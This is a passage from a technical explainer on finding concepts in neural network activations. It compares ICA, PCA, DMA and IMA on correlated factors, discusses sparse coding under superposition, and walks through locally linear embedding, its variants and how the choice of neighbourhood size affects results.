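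In the two-concept example, the channels record 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ and *s*₁ + 2*s*₂. Suppose that *s*₁ is added only to the first of two pixels and *s*₂ only to the second. The network's gradient matrix is then [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the first row of its inverse is (2/3, −1/3). These are the reading weights that ICA found for *s*₁, but this calculation doesn't use the correlation between the concepts.

Real gradients are noisy, so the practical version of DMA minimises an average over many images:

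*L*(**M**) = E‖**QQ**ᵀ − **I**‖².

**Q** is the product of **M** and the gradient matrix, with each entry replaced by its absolute value and each row then scaled to length 1. IMA uses the same formula without the absolute values.

IMA also requires two images between which the length of each factor's gradient changes by a different ratio. This is needed because perpendicular gradients of equal length stay perpendicular under any rotation, the same difficulty that PCA has with equal variances. Without this condition, IMA could not distinguish dividing the sky into left and right halves from dividing it into upper and lower halves.

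Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy these assumptions exactly. Even the jack-o'-lantern example violates DMA's assumption, since darkness changes the pixels of the pumpkin as well as the background.

### How the methods scored

Leemann and colleagues compared the methods with a score from 0 to 1, which is highest when each component predicts exactly one factor and each factor has its own component. They first tested the theory on two sets of simple images with exact gradients. In the first set, four bars changed brightness or position, each affecting different pixels, and all the gradients had the same size. DMA scored 1 and IMA failed. In the second set, a single bar changed colour, width and vertical position, so the factors affected the same pixels, and IMA succeeded while DMA failed.

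They then trained four types of autoencoder on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six known factors, such as floor colour and object size. They resampled the training scenes so that two factors were correlated, using three different pairs for a total of twelve cases, but computed the scores on uncorrelated scenes. They also trained a small convolutional classifier with a six-number embedding. Its eight classes depended on four two-valued factors, and some labels near class boundaries were wrong. In the table, σ is the spread of the difference between the two correlated factors, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

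| Method | Autoencoders, mean of 12 cases (σ = 0.4) | Classifier, no correlation | Classifier, σ = 0.2 | Classifier, σ = 0.15 | Classifier, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| ICA | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| IMA | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DMA | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

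DMA scored highest in 11 of the 12 autoencoder cases. ICA improved on the embedding's original axes in only two, and PCA in none. DMA's average gain over the original axes looks small partly because the score covers all six factors and only two were correlated. When Leemann and colleagues scored only those two, floor and background colour, DMA reached 0.75 to 0.87 and ICA 0.36 to 0.61.

The classifier is closer to the networks most researchers want to explain. ICA was by far the best method on it when the factors were uncorrelated, but its score halved under moderate correlation and fell below PCA's. The score recovered somewhat at the strongest correlation, probably because two factors that nearly always match behave like one. DMA did best whenever the factors were correlated, though it never scored above 0.44.

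DMA's advantage was much less clear on real photographs of a robot arm. DMA or IMA beat the autoencoders' original axes in 7 of 12 cases, and no method scored above 0.39. Leemann and colleagues suspect the cause was the autoencoders, whose reconstructions of the arm were blurry. DMA also took about 3.5 times as long to run as ICA.

The last experiment used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 annotated attributes, such as "primary color: white". Leemann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it and extracted 30 components from its 512-number embedding. The photographs have no recorded factors, so they compared the components with the attributes. They averaged each component over the images of each species, then took that component's highest rank correlation with any attribute. The mean over the 30 components was 0.56 for DMA, 0.54 for IMA, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39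 for ICA. ConceptSHAP, an earlier concept-discovery method with no guarantee of identifiability, scored 0.55, only slightly below DMA. PCA had the best single component, at 0.79, but its later ones were much worse.

Leemann and colleagues describe PCA and ICA as not much better than random directions on this test. Taking the best match among 312 attributes raises every method's score, including that of random directions. ICA may also have had too few samples if it ran on all 512 dimensions. Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA can need on the order of the fourth power of the dimension in samples, and even the square of 512 is about 262,000, far more than CUB's 11,788 photographs. ICA's low score is therefore weak evidence that correlated concepts were the cause.

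### More factors than channels

ICA, PCA, DMA and IMA all return no more components than there are channels, so under superposition they can't separate every concept. To isolate concept *i*, ICA needs weights **u** for which **u**ᵀ**d**ᵢ = 1 and **u**ᵀ**d**ⱼ = 0 for every other concept *j*. If the other concepts' directions span all the channels, the only vector perpendicular to all of them is zero, so no such weights exist. For example, if two channels encode three concepts along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the only weights that give zero for the first two concepts are (0, 0), which also give zero for the third.

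Sparse coding avoids this by assuming that only a few concepts are active at once. If exactly one of the three concepts is active, the activations lie on one of three lines, and each line corresponds to one concept. If two can be active, the activations (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

The general condition uses the spark of the directions, the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. In the example, the spark is 3. If at most *q* concepts are active at once, a spark above 2*q* guarantees that different concept values give different activations. If two different sets of values gave the same activations, their difference would be a combination of at most 2*q* directions that adds up to zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent.

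Squires and Ravikumar show that under this condition the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale, even though there are more concepts than channels. The concepts don't have to be independent, but every group of *q* concepts must occur together with nonzero probability, which seems unrealistic for photographs if *q* is more than a handful.

Klindt and colleagues cite a related result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With *N* concepts and *c* channels, recovery is very likely if

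*c* > *C* *q* log(*N*/*q*)

for some constant *C*. If *C* were 1, 512 channels would be enough for 10,000 concepts with 100 active at a time. Klindt and colleagues don't give a value for *C*, so this is only a rough guide. The result also assumes that the directions are known, whereas sparse coding has to learn them. It alternates between updating the directions and choosing concept values for each activation vector that minimise

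‖**a** − **Ds**‖² + λ Σ|*s*ᵢ|,

where the second term favours solutions with few active concepts. Repeating this search for millions of activation vectors is slow, so a sparse autoencoder replaces it with a single learned layer. Klindt and colleagues point to a proof that such a layer is too simple to recover the concepts optimally, even when the activations contain enough information to do so.

### Do classifiers encode factors linearly?

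Klindt and colleagues argue that training a classifier produces a linear encoding of the factors, from which sparse coding can recover each factor individually. They rely on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). The theorem states that the network's embedding is a linear function of the factors if the factors lie on a sphere and the network and its final linear layer reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

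Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a version for other distributions of factors, and their reasoning is easy to follow. Suppose the true probability of class *y* is proportional to exp(**w**ᵧ · **s**), while the network's prediction is proportional to exp(**u**ᵧ · **a**). Perfect training makes the two probabilities equal, so for any two classes *y* and *y*′,

(**u**ᵧ − **u**ᵧ′) · **a** = (**w**ᵧ − **w**ᵧ′) · **s**.

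Each pair of classes gives one linear equation, and enough different classes determine **a** as a linear function of **s**. The first assumption makes the log odds of the labels linear in the factors. If real labels depend on the factors in a more complicated way, the theorem doesn't apply.

Klindt and colleagues noted that the original theorem requires as many embedding dimensions as factors, whereas sparse coding is useful precisely when there are fewer dimensions than factors. Zhou and Klindt partly close this gap by showing that the requirement depends on *r*, the number of dimensions of the factor space that affect the labels. An embedding with at least *r* dimensions has a linear optimum, even if there are more factors than embedding dimensions. With fewer than *r*, the best encoding is generally nonlinear. In simulations with *r* = 8, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones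 with 2, 4 and 6 embedding dimensions, while both fitted almost perfectly with 8 and 10.

With 1,000 classes, *r* can be at most 999, so the 2,048-number final embedding of a standard ResNet-50 is large enough. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and it covers only the part of the embedding that the final linear layer uses. The remaining 1,049 or more dimensions could encode anything, linearly or nonlinearly. It would therefore make sense to project the embedding onto the directions that the final layer uses before running ICA or sparse coding.

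Zhou and Klindt also tested the sparse-coding step in simulations that met their assumptions. With one active factor per example, the components learned without labels had a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true factors. The correlation dropped considerably when more factors were active. Recovery can therefore fall well short of perfect even when it is possible in theory.

Another of their theorems gives conditions under which each channel encodes exactly one factor. The factors and activations must be non-negative, there must be as many channels as factors, and training must favour small activations. Real networks have polysemantic channels, so they must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

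### Checking the assumptions on a real network

Computing the components' kurtosis or negentropy is an easy way to check whether they are non-Gaussian. If two or more look Gaussian, their axes are arbitrary and not worth interpreting.

Independence is also partly testable. Uncorrelated components may still tend to take large values in the same patches. A correlation between their squared values would reveal this and show that the components don't fit the ICA model. Components that pass this test may still not match human concepts. If darkness and pumpkins both become more common in Halloween photographs, ICA might return a "Halloween" component along with what is left of the other two. All three could be independent, but none would equal darkness. If even a few concepts have labels, measuring the correlations between those concepts is a more direct check.

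Testing whether the encoding is linear, or whether the factors affect separate pixels, requires images that vary one factor at a time. Rendered scenes can provide these images, but a network could encode the same factors differently in photographs. Nobody can count the factors behind a set of photographs, so the assumption that there are no more factors than channels remains untested.

For a sparse autoencoder, Squires and Ravikumar suggest computing the spark of the learned directions after training. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries, but the spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. This bound is very cautious. Even the best arrangement of 10,000 directions in 512 channels has a μ of at least 0.043, so the bound can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 12 active concepts. A single pair of directions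 with a similarity of 0.5, as the directions for two dog breeds might have, lowers that limit to one.

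## How locally linear embedding works on activations

ICA and sparse coding treat each concept as a fixed pattern added to the channels. The angle of an edge may not fit this assumption. As an edge turns, some channels become active and others become inactive, so the activations trace a curve that can bend through many dimensions. Locally linear embedding was designed for data on curves and curved surfaces, called manifolds. Roweis and Saul (2000) introduced it in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*.

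Locally linear embedding (LLE) relies on small pieces of a smooth surface being nearly flat. It records each data point's position relative to its neighbours, then looks for a small set of coordinates that preserves these relative positions. In *Think Globally, Fit Locally*, Saul and Roweis (2003) compare this to cutting the surface into patches with scissors and laying them out on a flat sheet. Moving, turning or resizing a patch leaves the angles between its points unchanged.

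### Step 1: finding neighbours

LLE finds the *k* rows nearest to each row **a**ᵢ of the activation matrix by Euclidean distance. It never uses the distance between rows that are far apart.

The choice of distance therefore matters a great deal. A channel whose values are ten times larger than the others will largely decide which rows count as neighbours. *Manifold learning*, the guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, advises putting all variables on the same scale first. ICA doesn't need this, because whitening cancels any rescaling of the channels. Rows can also be compared by angle, as Roweis and Saul did with word counts from an encyclopedia, but for activations this would ignore the overall strength of the response.

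Taking one position per image is even more useful for LLE than for ICA. With all 196 positions, many of a row's nearest neighbours would probably come from the same photograph, so LLE would learn the layout of single images.

The links between neighbours must also connect the whole dataset. If sky patches were linked only to each other, LLE could return a coordinate with one value for all sky patches and another for everything else. Saul and Roweis recommend checking for separate groups first and running LLE on each. Exact duplicates can cause similar numerical problems. After ReLU, for example, several rows may be zero in every channel, and all but one of these should be removed.

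### Step 2: solving for the weights

LLE next looks for weights that rebuild each row from its neighbours as closely as possible. For row *i* it minimises

‖**a**ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ**a**ⱼ‖², subject to Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ = 1,

where *j* runs over the *k* neighbours. Because the weights sum to one, adding the same vector to every row doesn't change them. Rotating all the rows or multiplying them by the same number doesn't either. The weights thus describe the shape of the neighbourhood without reference to the original channels, so it makes sense to reuse them in a space with fewer dimensions.

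The solution needs only a small system of linear equations. Let **G** be the *k* × *k* matrix with entries

*G*ⱼₗ = (**a**ᵢ − **a**ⱼ) · (**a**ᵢ − **a**ₗ).

The program solves **Gw** = **1**, where **1** is a list of ones, and divides the answer by its sum.

This fails when **G** has no inverse, which happens if several sets of weights rebuild the point exactly. Saul and Roweis give the example of a point at the centre of a diamond with a neighbour at each corner. Weights of ½ on the left and right corners rebuild it exactly, and so do weights of ½ on the top and bottom corners or ¼ on all four. The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a small number to each diagonal entry of **G** and so favours small, even weights. In the diamond it selects ¼ for every corner. Saul and Roweis add Δ²/*k* times the sum of the diagonal, with Δ = 0.1 in their examples on artificial surfaces. With their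 8 neighbours, that is 0.00125 times the sum, close to the default of 0.001 in scikit-learn's *LocallyLinearEmbedding*.

Saul and Roweis expected this problem mainly when there are more neighbours than input dimensions, which is uncommon in a layer with 512 channels. But **G** is also nearly singular whenever the neighbours lie close to a flat patch with fewer than *k* dimensions, and LLE assumes that they do. If 12 neighbours lie on an almost flat two-dimensional patch, many different sets of weights rebuild the point almost equally well, so the regularisation partly determines the weights.

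### Step 3: finding the coordinates

LLE now fixes the weights and gives each row a short list of *d* coordinates, **y**ᵢ, chosen to minimise

Σᵢ ‖**y**ᵢ − Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ**y**ⱼ‖².

Setting every coordinate to zero would reduce this cost to zero, so LLE adds two constraints. Each coordinate must have mean 0, and the coordinates must be uncorrelated with variance 1:

Σᵢ **y**ᵢ = 0 and (1/*N*) Σᵢ **y**ᵢ**y**ᵢᵀ = **I**.

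Let **W** be the *N* × *N* matrix of all the weights, with zeros for rows that aren't neighbours. If **f** lists the values of one coordinate over all *N* rows, its cost is ‖(**I** − **W**)**f**‖² = **f**ᵀ**Mf**, where

**M** = (**I** − **W**)ᵀ(**I** − **W**).

The lists of a given length with the lowest reconstruction error are the eigenvectors of **M** with the smallest eigenvalues. The first is constant and has eigenvalue 0, because a weighted average of equal numbers is that same number when the weights sum to one. LLE discards it and keeps the next *d* eigenvectors.

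This calculation has no random start and no local minima, which is an advantage over FastICA. Computing more coordinates leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The coordinates are ordered by how smoothly their values change from neighbour to neighbour, smoothest first, rather than by variance as in PCA. Since every coordinate has variance 1, the output doesn't show how much the property behind it changes the activations.

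### An illustration: an edge turning through a full circle

As an idealised example, suppose we photograph an edge between a dark and a light area at *n* evenly spaced angles, covering a full turn, and record the activations at the centre of each image. Suppose also that the *n* rows of activations lie on a perfect circle.

With *k* = 2, each row's neighbours are the rows for the edges just before and just after it. Both are equally far from it, so each gets a weight of ½. LLE then finds coordinates in which every point is as close as possible to the midpoint of its two neighbours.

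Let θ be the angle of the edge and δ = 360°/*n* the step between successive edges, and try cos θ as a coordinate. The average over the two neighbours is

½ cos(θ − δ) + ½ cos(θ + δ) = cos δ cos θ.

The error is (1 − cos δ) cos θ, which is proportional to the coordinate, so cos θ is an eigenvector of **M** with eigenvalue (1 − cos δ)². The same calculation for sin θ gives the same eigenvalue. For 12 edges, δ is 30° and the eigenvalue is about 0.018. After scaling to variance 1, the first two coordinates are √2 cos θ and √2 sin θ, and plotting them against each other gives the circle.

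The angle takes up two coordinates because a closed loop can't be laid along a line without a break. Neither coordinate is the angle itself, and √2 cos θ, for example, has the same value for edges at 60° and 300°. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, √2 cos(θ − φ) and √2 sin(θ − φ) are an equally good solution for any φ, and which one the program returns is arbitrary. With many evenly spaced edges, the absolute correlation between the first coordinate and the angle could be anything from 0 to about 0.78, depending on φ. The two coordinates together determine the angle, apart from an unknown starting point and direction of turning.

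Requesting more coordinates wouldn't reveal more properties. The next two are proportional to cos 2θ and sin 2θ, with eigenvalue 0.25 for 12 edges, and only repeat information about the angle. Saul and Roweis discuss estimating the number of dimensions by counting the eigenvalues close to the smallest non-zero one. This would give two for the loop, though only one property varies. Saul and Roweis found the method unreliable in general and preferred to run PCA within each neighbourhood and count the directions with substantial variance.

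ICA cannot determine φ either. When the angles are spread evenly around a circle, an output along any direction in the circle's plane has the same distribution, with an excess kurtosis of −1.5. PCA does as well as LLE here, because a circle lies in a plane and two principal components can reproduce it.

LLE has an advantage over PCA if the loop bends. If the layer has many channels and each responds to a narrow range of angles, PCA needs additional pairs of components, proportional to the cosine and sine of 2θ, 3θ and so on, to follow the curve. LLE returns the same first two coordinates as before, because the weights are ½ and ½ whenever a point is equally far from its two neighbours.

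Evenly spaced edge angles are also unrealistic, because photographs of buildings and landscapes contain many horizontal and vertical edges. This uneven sampling would usually make the two eigenvalues slightly different. The program would then return a definite pair of coordinates, but the pair would depend on the mixture of angles in the sample.

### The cost of running LLE on many activation vectors

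Two of the three steps become slow as the number of rows grows. Comparing every row with every other takes time proportional to *cN*², where *c* is the number of channels. For a million rows of 512 channels, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, although approximate searches can avoid most of them. Solving for the weights takes time proportional to *cNk*³ and is usually the fastest step. Finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to *dN*² unless the program uses methods for matrices that are mostly zeros.

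Memory is manageable if the program never stores **M** in full. A dense matrix for a million rows would fill 8 terabytes, whereas **W** with 12 neighbours per row has 12 million non-zero entries. Eigenvector programs only need to multiply **M** by a vector, which they can do by applying **I** − **W** and then its transpose.

Rounding errors can be a harder limit, and adding data can make the problem worse. In the edge example, the first useful eigenvalue is approximately 4π⁴/*n*⁴. For a million edges that is 4 × 10⁻²², while double-precision arithmetic has a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a program working with **M** couldn't separate the cosine from the discarded constant. A loop with two neighbours per point is an extreme case, because eigenvalues shrink more slowly as points are added on surfaces with more dimensions.

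The largest dataset in Saul and Roweis's paper had 15,960 images of lips, and computing 20 eigenvectors took about 2.5 hours on a workstation of the time. Computers are much faster now, but sampling tens of thousands of rows is still sensible, because going from a million rows to 20,000 reduces the computation in steps that scale as *N*² by a factor of 2,500. In *Locally Linear Embedding and its Variants*, Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020) also survey landmark methods, which use a smaller set of points to approximate the embedding of a large dataset.

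### No fixed channel weights

An ICA component has a formula that turns any activation vector into a value. LLE outputs a table with *d* numbers for each sampled row, and generally no set of channel weights reproduces those numbers.

A researcher can fit such weights afterwards with a linear regression that predicts the coordinate from the channels. The share of variance it explains in held-out rows measures how close to linear the coordinate is. If the share is close to 1, the coordinate practically has a direction, which the researcher could add to the activations as with ICA. If the share is low, strengthening the property requires different changes to the channels in different places. For the edge, moving from 0° to 10° and moving from 90° to 100° change the activations in perpendicular directions, even on the perfect circle.

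### Placing a new image

LLE gives coordinates only to the rows it was run on. Rerunning it with a new row added is slow and can change the coordinates of all the old rows.

The usual approximation repeats the second step for the new activation vector **a**. It finds the *k* nearest rows in the original sample, solves for the weights *w*ⱼ that best rebuild **a** from them, and applies the same weights to their coordinates: **y** = Σ *w*ⱼ**y**ⱼ. Saul and Roweis tested this on 11,000 images of handwritten digits, using half of them to compute the embedding and interpolating coordinates for the rest. With only a few coordinates, simple classifiers made fewer errors on the new images than with the same number of principal components. The advantage disappeared as the number of coordinates approached 18, the neighbourhood size. The inputs were pixels, so the test doesn't show that interpolation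 works as well on a network's activations.

The interpolation requires keeping all the original rows. If an image changes gradually, the nearest neighbours of its activations eventually change, and the coordinates may shift abruptly at that point. An image unlike anything in the sample still gets coordinates, but they may be meaningless. A large distance to the nearest neighbours is a useful warning of this.

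A smoother alternative is to train a model on the pairs of activation vectors and coordinates. Saul and Roweis fitted a mixture of linear models, each covering one region of the surface, but a neural network could also be used. Ghojogh and colleagues describe two other approaches, based on eigenfunctions and on kernel mapping. All of these are approximations added after the embedding, so an error in a new image's coordinate can come from LLE or from the added model.

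### From a coordinate back to an activation vector

LLE has no built-in way to turn coordinates back into activations, but the interpolation also works in reverse. One finds the nearest neighbours of a point in the embedding, solves for the weights that rebuild the point from them, and uses those weights to combine the neighbours' activation vectors.

For a point halfway between the edges at 0° and 30° on the circle, this gives the average of their activations. The result points in the right direction but lies inside the true loop, at 97% of its radius. The weights can also be negative, so the result may contain negative activations, as ICA reconstructions can. Saul and Roweis describe a version of LLE that allows only non-negative weights. The same restriction would prevent negative activations here, since a non-negative combination of non-negative activations can't go below zero.

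Varying one coordinate while holding the others at zero, as Dey and colleagues did for ICA, can be badly misleading. In the edge example, this sweep passes through the centre of the circle, where no edge lies. To show an edge turning, both coordinates have to change together so that the path follows the circle.

Thakare and Akugri (2025), in *Manifold Decoders*, instead trained a neural network to turn LLE coordinates back into images. They used 25,000 celebrity photographs, with 50 neighbours and 256 coordinates per image. The reconstruction loss was 0.0484, compared with 0.0173 for an autoencoder, which learned its code and decoder together. Pictures decoded from newly generated coordinates were much worse. Although the inputs were again pixels, the result is a reason for caution about any picture decoded from a part of the embedding that contains no real data.

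It is safer to display the real image patches whose coordinates lie closest to the chosen point, because their activations are known. However, these patches can't show values that fall between the samples.

### What modified and Hessian LLE change

Both variants replace the single set of regularised weights for each point. Zhang and Wang, in *MLLE*, demonstrated the problem with relying on a single set by running standard LLE on 20 points that were already two-dimensional, so a correct embedding would return the same layout. With *k* = 4, two different sets of exactly optimal weights gave errors of 1.28 and 0.25, even after the best linear alignment with the true positions. Regularised weights gave an error of 0.40.

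Standard LLE can go wrong when the points lie on a square grid. Each interior point is at the centre of a diamond formed by its four neighbours, and regularisation gives each neighbour a weight of ¼. The grid coordinates *x* and *y* satisfy these weights exactly, but so does the saddle-shaped function *x*² − *y*². Away from the grid's boundary, standard LLE therefore cannot distinguish the correct coordinates from a bent one.

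Modified LLE uses several independent sets of weights for each point, up to *k* − *d* of them, and adds up their reconstruction errors. On the grid with *d* = 2, it can require every point to be the midpoint both of its left and right neighbours and of its upper and lower neighbours. The saddle *x*² − *y*² does not meet this requirement. Zhang and Wang report that the extra computation is negligible, since finding neighbours and eigenvectors takes most of the time. With 10 neighbours on a rolled-up sheet with a hole in it, standard LLE strongly distorted the sheet, while modified LLE recovered it well.

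The function *xy* still passes both midpoint tests on the grid. Detecting it requires more neighbours, such as those along the diagonals. Hessian LLE, which Donoho and Grimes proposed in 2003, deals with such functions directly by estimating the second derivatives of a candidate coordinate along the surface within each neighbourhood. It then finds the coordinates whose second derivatives are smallest overall. The second derivatives of *x* and *y* are all zero, but *x*² − *y*² and *xy* both have nonzero ones.

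According to Saul and Roweis, Hessian LLE, unlike standard LLE, is guaranteed with unlimited data to recover any surface that can be flattened without stretching onto a connected open region of ordinary space, even if the region has holes. The possible angles of an edge form a closed loop, which can't be flattened this way, so the angle would still need two coordinates.

The scikit-learn implementation of Hessian LLE requires the number of neighbours, *k*, to exceed *d*(*d* + 3)/2, where *d* is the number of coordinates. That means at least 6 neighbours for 2 coordinates, 66 for 10 and 1,326 for 50. Larger neighbourhoods are less likely to be flat. Modified LLE only needs *k* to exceed *d*, so it is probably more practical if a layer varies in more than a few ways. Neither variant provides channel weights, an inverse or coordinates for new images.

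### How the assumptions of ICA and LLE differ

| | ICA | LLE |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the activations | sums of fixed channel patterns | a smooth surface with few dimensions |
| Properties behind them | independent, at most one Gaussian | continuous, with no requirement of independence |
| Sampling | enough rows to measure non-Gaussianity | rows close together everywhere on the surface |
| Scale of the channels | irrelevant after full whitening | affects which rows are neighbours |
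| Number of components | at most the number of channels | fewer than *k* |
| What stays undetermined | order, sign and scale | sign, and rotation among equal eigenvalues |

The sampling requirement is hard to meet with photographs. Saul and Roweis want each point to have about 2*d* neighbours on a roughly flat patch, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the surface. Covering one property at ten levels takes ten rows, but covering every combination of six such properties takes a million. If 20 properties vary independently from one image patch to the next, no practical sample will cover the surface, although ICA could still separate the properties if each had its own direction.

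Rare concepts that are either present or absent, such as wheels, also suit ICA better, because they are strongly non-Gaussian. Patches with wheels may form a separate clump, in which case the smooth surface that LLE assumes would not exist. LLE is most plausible for images in which a few properties, such as angle, position or lighting, change gradually while everything else stays fixed.

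## How neighbourhood size changes what the embedding shows

LLE rebuilds each row of the activation matrix from *k* neighbours, and the user chooses *k*. Depending on that choice, the same activations can appear as a few clusters, a smooth surface or something close to a linear projection. The effect of a very small or very large *k* can be derived mathematically. For values in between, the result depends on the data, and most of the direct evidence comes from toy surfaces.

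### Too few neighbours

If *k* is so small that the rows fall into separate groups, with all of each row's neighbours inside its own group, then a coordinate that has one constant value per group has zero error, because a row's neighbours all share its value. This is the lowest possible error, and the same as that of the constant coordinate LLE discards.

With *p* groups, *p* independent coordinates are constant within each group. One of them is constant across the whole sample, so LLE discards it and keeps the other *p* − 1. A researcher who asks for *p* − 1 coordinates or fewer will therefore get only group labels, with no information about differences within a group. If wheel patches form one of two groups, the first coordinate has one value for wheels and another for everything else, like the ICA wheel component described earlier. Such a coordinate can match a human concept very well,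 but it shows only that the sample had a gap. With three or more groups, these coordinates all have eigenvalue zero, so the program returns an arbitrary rotation of the labels.

A separate group needs at least *k* + 1 rows, since it must contain each row's *k* neighbours as well as the row itself. With 20,000 rows and *k* = 12, there could still be as many as 1,538 groups.

Neighbour links go one way, so a connectivity check that ignores their direction can miss this problem. If some blurred patches have both sky and wall patches as neighbours, but no sky or wall patch has a blurred patch as a neighbour, the graph can pass the check. LLE can still give all sky patches one value, all wall patches another and the blurred patches values in between, with zero error. Saul and Roweis also mention a stricter condition, strong connectivity, which requires a path from any row to any other that follows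 the direction of the links.

The groups may not be real. *Selection of the Number of Neighbours of Each Data Point*, a paper on LLE, warns that a small *k* can break a continuous surface into false pieces and gives an example with *k* = 5. Whether or not the data has gaps, *k* must also be larger than the dimension of the surface, because a row's *k* neighbours span at most *k* − 1 dimensions. Saul and Roweis found that *k* usually has to exceed the surface's dimension by some margin. Two neighbours were enough for the loop of edge angles because a loop is a one-dimensional curve, even though it takes up two coordinates.

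### More neighbours than channels

Now suppose that *k* is larger than the number of channels, *c*, and that the neighbours spread out in every direction of the channel space. There are then weights that sum to one and rebuild the row exactly:

**a**ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ**a**ⱼ.

Take any linear function of the activations, *f*(**a**) = **u** · **a** + *b*. Its weighted average over the neighbours is

Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(**a**ⱼ) = **u** · Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ**a**ⱼ + *b* Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ = **u** · **a**ᵢ + *b* = *f*(**a**ᵢ).

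Every linear function therefore has zero error. LLE's constraints don't determine the coordinates uniquely, because every rotation of the whitened activations satisfies them. LLE has no counterpart to ICA's search for non-Gaussian outputs, so the coordinates it returns depend on the regularisation.

In a layer with 28 channels, *k* = 29 neighbours can be enough to rebuild a row, so an ordinary choice such as 30 is too large. A layer with 512 channels would need 513 neighbours if the neighbours spanned all its dimensions, but they often span fewer. If ReLU leaves only 20 channels active in a row and its neighbours, 21 neighbours can be enough. The same is true if the researcher first reduces the 512 channels to 20 principal components to save time. The limit on *k* therefore depends on how many dimensions the neighbours occupy, which PCA within the neighbourhood can estimate.

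The 12 edges on a perfect circle are a small example, with two channels and *k* = 4. Weights of 0.683 on the two nearest edges and −0.183 on the next two rebuild each row exactly. The eigenvalue for cos θ and sin θ, which was 0.018 with two neighbours, drops to 0. This does no harm, because on a circle the linear functions happen to be the right coordinates.

Linear functions give the wrong coordinates for an S-shaped sheet in three dimensions, because they produce a flat view in which the folds of the S can overlap. Saul and Roweis nevertheless unrolled such a sheet with eight neighbours. They call regularisation essential here. Without it, by the argument above, the flat views would have had zero error, and LLE would have returned them instead of the unrolled coordinates.

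*Think globally, fit locally under the Manifold Setup* (Wu and Wu, 2017) works out how much regularisation LLE needs as the number of rows grows. Ideally, LLE's error would approximate the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which compares a function's value at a point on a surface with its average nearby. The operator's smoothest functions are good coordinates for the surface. Wu and Wu first analysed a version of LLE that uses all rows within a fixed distance. They found that the result also depends on how densely the rows cover the surface if there is too much regularisation, and on how the surface bends in the surrounding space if there is too little. On a circle in two dimensions, too little regularisation makes LLE approximate an operator proportional to *f*″″ + *f*″, which is zero for cos θ and sin θ, as in the 12-edge example.

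They also tested LLE on a harder loop, made of 4,096 one-dimensional projections of a standard medical test image. Each projection had 128 numbers and was taken from a different angle. Only the angle varied, so the data formed a closed curve in 128 dimensions. The first three principal components did not recover the loop, and LLE also had difficulty unless the regularisation was right. These data were not network activations, but they resemble the edge-angle case closely enough that a single LLE run with default settings is weak evidence.

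Changing *k* can also change the regularisation, because Saul and Roweis's formula divides by *k* and scikit-learn's default does not. The two add nearly the same amount at *k* = 8, but at *k* = 50 scikit-learn adds five times as much.

### Between the extremes

On a surface with *d* dimensions, the distance to the *k*-th neighbour is roughly proportional to

(*k* / (*NP*))^(1/*d*),

where *N* is the number of rows and *P* is their density at that point. On a two-dimensional surface, quadrupling *k* doubles the radius of the neighbourhood.

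If the neighbourhood radius grows larger than the gap between two folds of the surface, rows on opposite folds become neighbours and LLE treats both folds as one patch. For example, edges at 0° and 180° have the same orientation but with light and dark reversed. Their activations may be close together if a layer responds mostly to orientation. A small *k* could keep them apart and recover the full 360° of edge direction, while a larger *k* could link them and produce a coordinate for orientation alone. Both results would look meaningful to a human observer.

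Larger neighbourhoods also smooth out small bends. This is useful if the bends are noise, but if they carry information about a concept, a large *k* will lose it. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) estimated the dimension of 16,000 noisy points along a one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space. The estimate was almost 3 from the very nearest neighbours, because at that scale the noise spreads in all directions, and 1.006 from neighbours ranked around 30th.

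Fine concepts can merge into coarser ones in the same way. If a sample contains 40 patches of Samoyed dogs, each has only 39 other Samoyed patches as possible neighbours, so when *k* is 40 or more, it must have at least one neighbour of another kind, quite possibly another white dog. Raising *k* further could bring in other dogs and then other animals, and the coordinates could then vary mainly between these broader groups.

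Saul and Roweis tested 12 values of *k* between 5 and 60 on the S-shaped sheet. LLE recovered the two dimensions over a wide range of values but failed at the smallest and largest. For convolutional activations, the closest evidence on smoothing and the mixing of classes comes from studies that measured neighbourhoods without running LLE. Short-cuts or merged concepts may plausibly appear in an LLE embedding of a layer, but this still needs a direct test.

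### Whose neighbours are whose in an image network

Doimo took 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and found each image's 30 nearest neighbours at many of the roughly 150 layers of the classifier ResNet152. The comparison used all of a layer's activations for each image, so the neighbours were whole images rather than patches.

For most of the network, few of an image's neighbours belonged to its class. Their share was 10% at layer 142, compared with about 0.3% by chance, and then rose to 72% within the last few layers. In the middle of the network, consecutive layers shared about 95% of their neighbours, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. Just after layer 142, a single layer replaced 45%. Doimo found that these trends held over a wide range of both *k* and the number of images.

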